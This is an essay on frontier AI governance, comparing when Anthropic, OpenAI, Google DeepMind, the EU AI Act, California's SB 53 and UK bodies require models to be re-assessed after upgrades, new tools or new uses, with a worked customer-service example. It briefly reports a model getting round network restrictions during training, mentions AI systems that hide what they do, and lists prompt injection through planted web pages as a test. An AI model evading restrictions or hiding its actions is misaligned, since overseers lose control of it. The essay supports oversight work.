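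Under this rule, a series of small improvements can't go unanalysed for long. If Anthropic skips the analysis for several modest upgrades, it must compare the next model with the last one it analysed, so the difference grows with each upgrade it skips. The regular Risk Report should also cover those upgrades within six months.

If Anthropic concludes that a model used only by its own staff poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model. Staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before Anthropic published the model's system card. A similar delay would break today's rule only if Anthropic had reached its conclusion more than 30 days before publishing.

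OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "High" and "Critical" thresholds and addresses disasters that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties and covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

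Under the legal text, OpenAI updates its report on a model sold in the EU if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. The text's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

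Google DeepMind builds its policy around "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.0 of the policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company also sets a lower alert threshold so that it has warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

Suppose scores rise by 2 points a month, the danger begins at 80, and the company tests every six months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

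80 − (6 × 2) = 68.

This works only while progress stays on trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. In this example, a seven-month lead would add another 14 points, so a developer's last model could score 67 and its next one 93 without triggering an alert.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
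|---|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Publishes an analysis if it is "significantly more capable" | Tests frontier models before release; may run quick tests on updates | Assesses new frontier models, and later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |
| Elapsed time | Report every 3–6 months | Decision every 6 months on whether to update | Regular tests with an alert threshold |
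| New tools or uses | No separate trigger between reports | Update if they materially increase risk | Tests include scaffolds that others are likely to build |
| Internal use | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Safeguards during development at "Critical" | Review of large-scale internal use at some research thresholds |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

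None of the three developers now retests a model each time computation grows by a fixed multiple. Anthropic has no separate trigger for new tools, but one of its thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, if those systems also have a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. A model could therefore cross this threshold when a company gives it more access, even if its weights stay the same.

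### What has to follow

OpenAI attaches the strictest consequences to its thresholds. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the "Critical" standard, it has to halt further development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

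Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to publish its reasoning and maintain the safeguards it has planned. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone, because less careful developers might then set the pace of AI development. It does promise to delay development or release if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

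### If a test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that these tests are meant to find an upper bound. The objection is fair because a developer who wants to release a model needs to know that it is below the threshold. OpenAI responds by adding a safety margin and sometimes by treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule out that it is, as it did with Astra.

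If a test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, a better prompt or scaffold can make an assessment out of date even when the model has not changed. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update a report do not include new elicitation techniques. OpenAI does allow for quick tests whenever it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, and a new technique could give it such a reason, but someone at the company would have to notice the technique and decide that it mattered.

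### The EU's rules for products and models

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems depend largely on the "intended purpose", which is the use, setting and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from the start. This is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The researchers who turned their drug-discovery software towards nerve agents said that this misuse had never occurred to them, but failing to think of a predictable misuse doesn't exempt a provider from the duty.

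A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a bank starts using its chatbot to judge whether customers are creditworthy, for example, the chatbot enters a high-risk category, and the bank can become legally responsible as its provider.

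Most of the Act's high-risk categories cover areas such as employment, credit and policing. Giving a shopping assistant the ability to run code may make it much better at hacking without moving it into any high-risk category.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals more directly with dangerous abilities. METR reports that developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also update their report on a model if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. The code's examples include further training, extra tools, more computation while the model runs, changed uses and serious incidents. Evidence that the original tests were inaccurate also counts, and that would cover a better elicitation technique. A developer that makes a change deliberately must finish the new assessment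 before putting the changed model on the market.

The EU is less strict with companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. The tools and scaffolds that Davidson and colleagues studied needed far less computation than that, yet some greatly improved performance.

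### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. As passed in 2025, it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

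The law lets each developer decide when a modification is substantial enough, but the developer must explain in its published framework how it decides. A developer could choose a definition that few modifications would meet. Outsiders can compare the published definition with what the company does, though, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Developers must also review the framework at least once a year and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

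*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach makes sense while nobody knows which triggers work best, because governments can learn from what companies disclose. But it depends on the state having people who can check those disclosures, and Singer and colleagues warn that California needs to strengthen its ability to do so.

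### Risks that arise during training

A rule that takes effect at release is too late for a model that causes harm during training. Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes got round network restrictions while it was being trained. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks are emerging earlier in development. The institute proposes to work with companies on new technical practices and controls, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not asking for the power to impose them.

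Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new abilities can emerge at each level.

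The UK has little power to enforce any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says UK regulation lacks such a power, as well as controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop.

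### A worked example

OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Any developer could do the same by listing each assumption in an assessment and what would invalidate it.

Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on another developer's model and sells it to online shops. The assistant has no web access, and the company assesses it and concludes that it can't give anyone substantial help with hacking or biological weapons. Over the next year, the company adds a search engine, lets the assistant run code so that it can calculate refunds, and signs up a pharmaceutical client.

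| Assumption in the assessment | Change that defeats it | Signal that would reveal this | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows only its training data and the shops' help pages | Search | Search engine appears in the list of tools | Biology and hacking questions with search on |
| Nobody outside can feed it instructions except through the chat | Search | It follows instructions hidden on a web page | Attacks through planted web pages |
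| It can write text but can't act on other computers | Code execution | Programs installed, or unexpected network traffic | Cyber range with the same tools and permissions |
| It works for only a few minutes at a time | Code execution | Rising token use in the longest sessions | Hacking tests with a larger token budget |
| Users are shoppers without laboratories | Pharmaceutical client | New contract; more questions about chemistry and biology | Expert red teaming and an uplift trial with trained scientists |
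| Filters block most questions about dangerous biology | The client asks for an exemption to do its normal work | Exemption request; fewer blocked questions | Biology tests with the client's filter settings |
| The company can read the conversations | The client insists on a private deployment | Conversations missing from the records | Check of the client's own monitoring, using planted examples |
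| The original tests drew out the assistant's full ability | Somebody publishes a better scaffold | Success on a task that the assistant used to fail | All the failed tasks, with the new scaffold |

Some signals appear earlier than others. The company knows about a new tool or contract in advance, so it can test the assistant first. Unexpected network traffic appears only after the assistant has started acting, when testing may be too late to prevent harm.

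Testing the changes separately could miss a danger that needs all of them. A trained chemist might learn little from the search results alone, but more from an assistant that can find a paper, run the calculations in it and correct its own mistakes. Three changes allow eight possible versions of the product, including the original, which is the only one the company has assessed. The company can save work by testing the version with all three changes first. If that version fails every dangerous task by a wide margin, the others will probably fail too, although extra tools occasionally make a model perform worse. If it succeeds, the company can find out which changes matter by running three more rounds of tests, each with a different change removed.

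Quite possibly, none of the rules above would require these tests. The model's weights have not changed, so Anthropic's trigger for a more capable model would not apply even if Anthropic had made it. OpenAI's example of new integrations refers to its own systems, and OpenAI may not know what a customer has connected. The company selling the assistant is probably too small for SB 53 to cover, and customer service isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. Only the seller knows about all three changes, so it is best placed to keep the list of assumptions and repeat the tests.

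### How often is often enough?

Constant re-testing would be expensive. Suppose the company makes 50 changes a year, a full assessment takes 40 working days and a quick one takes 2. A full assessment after every change would take 2,000 working days. If the company starts with quick tests and only 5 changes call for a full assessment, the total falls to

(50 × 2) + (5 × 40) = 300.

However, the quick tests will miss some dangers. If three of the changes are dangerous and a quick test has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will catch all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the company would still need an occasional full assessment.

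Some tests are too slow to repeat often. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the participants' work alone lasted eight weeks. Hacking tests can also cause harm, so AISI suspended its riskiest ones after the July incident.

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer tests on a fixed schedule, but models can improve a lot between tests. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November figures suggest, it grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A rule that requires a new assessment whenever training computation grows by a fixed multiple would miss gains from new tools and longer running times. A rule based on reaching a fixed test score stops being useful once models score near the maximum.

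A word like "significant" can cover these cases, including ones nobody has thought of. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the word applies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the basic principle of Anthropic's new policy and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February, saying that the threshold has proved hard to define. The revisions may well be improvements, but a threshold that changes as models approach it reassures outsiders less than a fixed one would.

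I think fixed triggers are better than judgment for deciding when to test a system, but not for deciding what the results mean. A new tool, a new kind of customer, a new model or three months without a test could each automatically require a quick check, so a company couldn't dismiss a change as too minor to examine. Experts could then decide whether the results call for a full assessment, and publish their reasons.

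### Who checks that companies keep their promises?

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. They could find that a Risk Report was late but might not challenge a poor judgment that a new model was not "significantly more capable".

Outside reviewers can go further by examining the reasoning itself, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report. But Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the automated-research threshold a very high bar.

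GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, who would publish detailed reports at least every three months. These assessors could see a new internal model or a change in its permissions without waiting for the company to decide that either was significant. In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for embedded evaluators, risk assessments, and testing and auditing to become part of US law (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Even an evaluator inside the AI developer, though, would probably not see what the customer-service company had connected to its assistant.
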